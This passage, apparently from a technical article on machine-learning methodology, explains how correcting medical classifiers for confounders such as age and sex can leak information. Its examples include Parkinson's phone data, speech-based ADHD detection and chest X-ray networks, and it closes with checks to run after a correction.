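| Women | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0 |

After the correction, the feature averages zero in both men and women, so its correlation with sex is zero and a linear model predicting sex from it gives it no weight. But its values are still different for each sex, 0.4 and −0.6 for men and 0.6 and −0.4 for women, so a decision tree with thresholds at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 can identify everyone's sex.

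Before the correction, the feature detects sex poorly, with an AUC of 0.60, which gives an AUC of 0.56 for the disease in the phone study. After the correction, it detects sex perfectly, and its AUC for the disease is 0.80. The subtraction adds information about sex to the feature because the software uses each person's sex to choose which average to subtract.

The averages don't have to differ much. If 50.1% of men and 49.9% of women had the feature, the corrected feature would still take four distinct values, which a tree could separate.

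### The Parkinson's phone data

Chaibub Neto and colleagues encountered this problem in real data. They tried three corrections for age on the 796 patients and 3,148 controls from mPower. They applied each correction to both the training and test sets, then checked the random forests' scores with the tests of dependence described earlier.

After matching, age no longer predicted the diagnosis by either rank or distance correlation, and the scores still separated patients from controls of the same age. Weighting improved the balance but left some of the link between age and diagnosis. Distance correlation detected this remaining link in all 30 data splits, but rank correlation missed it in some.

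After residualisation, the scores still depended on age among people with the same diagnosis, although the method seemed to work best because its AUC was higher than without any correction. The four features that had mattered least to the original random forest became the four most important, and after residualisation they had the strongest nonlinear links with age of all 50 features. The one with the strongest link was a yes/no feature.

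The same problem as in the four-value example occurs with exact age. Suppose 20% of 30-year-olds and 60% of 70-year-olds have a feature, and the share rises linearly between those ages. A 30-year-old's corrected value is 0.8 with the feature and −0.2 without it, and a 70-year-old's is 0.4 or −0.6. A value of 0.6 can only belong to a 50-year-old who has the feature. The corrected feature is uncorrelated with age, yet each person's exact age can be worked out from it, and in mPower age predicts the diagnosis well.

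### How common is leakage?

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) studied the effect systematically in *Confound-leakage* and named it. As a stress test, they used the label itself as the confounder, the strongest one possible. Residualising the features on the label should remove everything useful for predicting it, at least for a linear model. They ran this test on ten public datasets, five with yes/no outcomes and five with numerical ones, and always fitted the residualising regression on training data only.

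Logistic regression did worse after the correction, as it should. Nonlinear models often did better. Decision trees improved on eight of the ten datasets, random forests and small neural networks on seven, and a nonlinear support vector machine on five. In a dataset of bank customers, a small decision tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98, although the corrected features were almost identical to the originals (median correlation 0.99).

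A rise in AUC after residualisation can be legitimate if the confounder was masking a real signal. Shuffling each feature among the people before residualising tests for this, because shuffled features can't be related to the outcome. In the bank data, a tree trained on the shuffled features had an AUC of 0.48 without residualisation and 0.99 with it, so everything it had learned came from the correction.

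They identified two causes. The first is limited precision, as in the four-value example. A yes/no feature that was exactly balanced between the two outcomes gave an AUC of 0.50 after correction, but swapping two of its values within each fold raised this to 1.00. In a heart disease dataset, correction shrank a tree using two yes/no features from 117 nodes to 5 and raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.99. Features with more than two values can also leak, and rounding a random numerical feature was enough to cause it.

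The other cause of leakage is a skewed feature. Suppose every woman has a value near 1, while half the men are near 1 and half near 3. A decision tree can distinguish only the men near 3 from the women. The averages are 1 for women and 2 for men, so subtracting them moves the women to about 0 and the men to about −1 or 1, and the tree can then distinguish all the men from the women. In simulations with 100 random features, residualisation leaked the outcome when the features were skewed but not when they were bell-shaped.

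Nobody would use the label as a confounder in practice, so the team also simulated weaker confounders, whose correlations with the outcome ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Performance rose after correction on five of the ten datasets for at least one of these correlations, and stronger confounders caused more leakage. Leakage is therefore a common risk with nonlinear models, but not inevitable.

### Two studies of speech

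The same team then looked at a clinical problem, detecting attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech, using data from 126 people with 6,016 features each. A random forest's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 after the researchers removed age, sex, education and a depression score from the features. An AUC of 0.86 is high enough to look promising for clinical use.

The depression score was responsible. Regressing out that score alone raised the AUC to 0.91, and shuffled speech features reached 0.84 after the same correction. The score had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis. If scores followed a bell curve in both groups, the questionnaire alone would have an AUC of about 0.86. The classifier that appeared to detect ADHD in the voice after correction for depression was probably relying largely on the depression questionnaire. Fitting the regression only on healthy people did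 not solve the problem, as the shuffled features still reached 0.79.

Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, describe how they nearly published such a result. They recorded 231 healthy people talking, extracted 264 features of rhythm, pitch and tone, and tried to predict 66 measures of mental performance after removing the effects of sex, age and education. They could predict only two measures well, both of them completion times on a test in which people connect circles in order. With the standard linear correction, the speech features explained 26% of the variance in the easier part of the test and about 20% in the harder part. The researchers note that they could have explained this by citing shared brain regions and agreement with earlier studies.

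Predictions were better with the correction than without it, which should not happen if the correction only removes information. In a permutation test that kept the link between the confounders and the times, shuffled speech features did at least as well as the real ones in 20% of shuffles for the easier part and 1.7% for the harder part. So the speech features may carry some real signal for the harder part, but there is little evidence of any for the easier part. The improvement from the correction was fairly small in this study, so the case for leakage is weaker than for ADHD.

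### When two corrections agree

A fall in the AUC does not show that a correction worked. Wang and colleagues corrected their walking classifier for age and walking speed in two ways. Residualising all 37 features lowered the average AUC from 0.832 to 0.756, and dropping the nine features that measure step durations lowered it to 0.755. They took the similarity of the two results as support for both.

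In their second group of people, however, residualisation reduced performance by 0.087 and dropping the durations reduced it by 0.003, so the agreement in the first group may have been partly due to chance. Dropping the durations does not remove all information about speed, because the twelve features measuring step variability also correlate with speed (median absolute correlation 0.57). The researchers acknowledge that their linear regression left some nonlinear dependence, which a random forest can use. Leakage could also have hidden part of the loss, since a correction can remove one part of the confounder's signal and add another.

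### Networks trained to ignore the confounder

Müller and Berens compared corrections for neural networks on chest X-rays in which 95% of the training images followed a link between sex and pleural effusion. Most of their methods split the network's final features into two parts, one for predicting effusion and one for predicting sex, and penalise any dependence between them. The methods differ in how they measure dependence. One uses distance correlation, and another, called MINE, trains an extra network to estimate how much information the two parts share. The last column below shows how often a simple classifier could identify a person's sex from the features meant for effusion, where 50% is chance:

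| Method | AUC, no link in test data | AUC, link reversed | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Resampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Training against a sex classifier | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and resampling | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Resampling, the simplest method, recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Adding distance correlation hid sex much better but hardly changed the AUC. MINE did as well without resampling but took 52 minutes to train, compared with 3 for distance correlation with resampling. Good predictions did not require hiding the confounder here. The same was true for handwritten digits, where resampling left the thickness of the writing 84% identifiable but kept the AUC at 0.97 when the link between thickness and digit was reversed.

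The maximum mean discrepancy penalty did badly, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.49 on the X-rays. Müller and Berens suggest it may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. A more basic problem is that the form they used measures whether the two parts have the same distribution, not whether they are independent, so two identical copies of the same features would incur almost no penalty.

These results apply to one confounder that the developers knew about and had recorded. A network that can no longer use that cue may turn to another. The methods could also learn from the images, about 5% of the total, in which the link between the confounder and the diagnosis did not hold. They would have much less to learn from in a study with no such images.

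Kurian and colleagues take a milder approach to age because it is medically informative and they don't want to hide it completely. After one pass through the training data, they measure the network's error for each person and fit a straight line to the errors against age, separately for people with and without the disease. For the rest of training, they penalise the slope. People far from the overall trend get less weight, as do batches with little variety in age.

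In tests with different age gaps between training and test patients, average separation, the measure of age-dependent errors from an earlier section, fell from 32% to 21% per decade for an enlarged heart and from 18% to 8% for effusion. The AUC fell by less than 0.004. That is a useful improvement for such a small loss of AUC, though much of the dependence on age remains. The penalty and the measure both respond to steady trends, so both could miss errors concentrated in middle age, for example.

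Other corrections held up less well when the ages shifted. Training the network to hide age reduced separation for an enlarged heart to 22% when the training and test ages were similar, but separation rose back to 32% with the largest shift. Drawing each training batch so that all ages were equally common made separation slightly worse on average, at 35%. This balancing doesn't break the link between age and disease, because the older people in each batch are still more likely to be ill.

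### Checks after a correction

The right check depends on what the correction was supposed to change:

| Correction | What to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | AUC of age and sex alone among the matched people; who was dropped | AUC away from 0.5; the dropped patients differ from the rest |
| Weighting or resampling | Link between confounder and diagnosis in the reweighted data, including curved links | A link remains, or a few people carry most of the weight |
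| Residualisation | Whether a nonlinear model can predict the confounder from the corrected features | It does better than chance |
| Confounder as an input | AUC of the confounder alone; AUC in people with a different imbalance | The full model adds little, or its AUC drops |
| Hiding the confounder | Whether a new classifier, of another type, can read it from the features | It can, and the AUC drops when the link is reversed |

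*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* checks its corrections for two confounders, sex and recruitment site. After each correction, it tests whether the brain features predict drinking, sex and site, and whether sex and site predict drinking. After resampling, sex and site should predict drinking no better than chance, while residualisation should leave the brain features unable to predict sex or site.

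Hamdan and colleagues recommend that analysts using residualisation measure how strongly the confounder is related to the label and the features, then compare the results with and without the correction. If the correction raises the AUC, they advise shuffling the features, residualising them and training again. An AUC above chance after shuffling suggests leakage, in which case another correction is safer. An AUC at chance does not rule out leakage. In one of their simulations, the leak depended on how the feature was distributed at each value of the confounder. Ordinary shuffling missed the leak because it destroyed that pattern, but shuffling separately within each value revealed it.

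*Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* notes that replacing features with rank-based values after residualisation may bring the confounder back. With 100 men and 100 women in the four-value example, the corrected values have the same average in both sexes, but their average ranks are 86.5 for men and 114.5 for women, so even a linear model could use the ranks to tell the sexes apart. Analysts should therefore run their checks on the final features, after every other step.

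The most direct check is to score the corrected classifier on people among whom the confounder and the diagnosis are unrelated. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* describes how to build such a test set when the confounder is continuous, such as age. The method starts with everyone and removes people four at a time, favouring those whose combination of age and diagnosis is over-represented, until age no longer predicts the diagnosis. The removed people form the training set. The analyst should repeat this with different random choices and compare the test sets. If they contain mostly the same people, age and diagnosis are so closely linked that the study effectively has only one small group on which to test the classifier.
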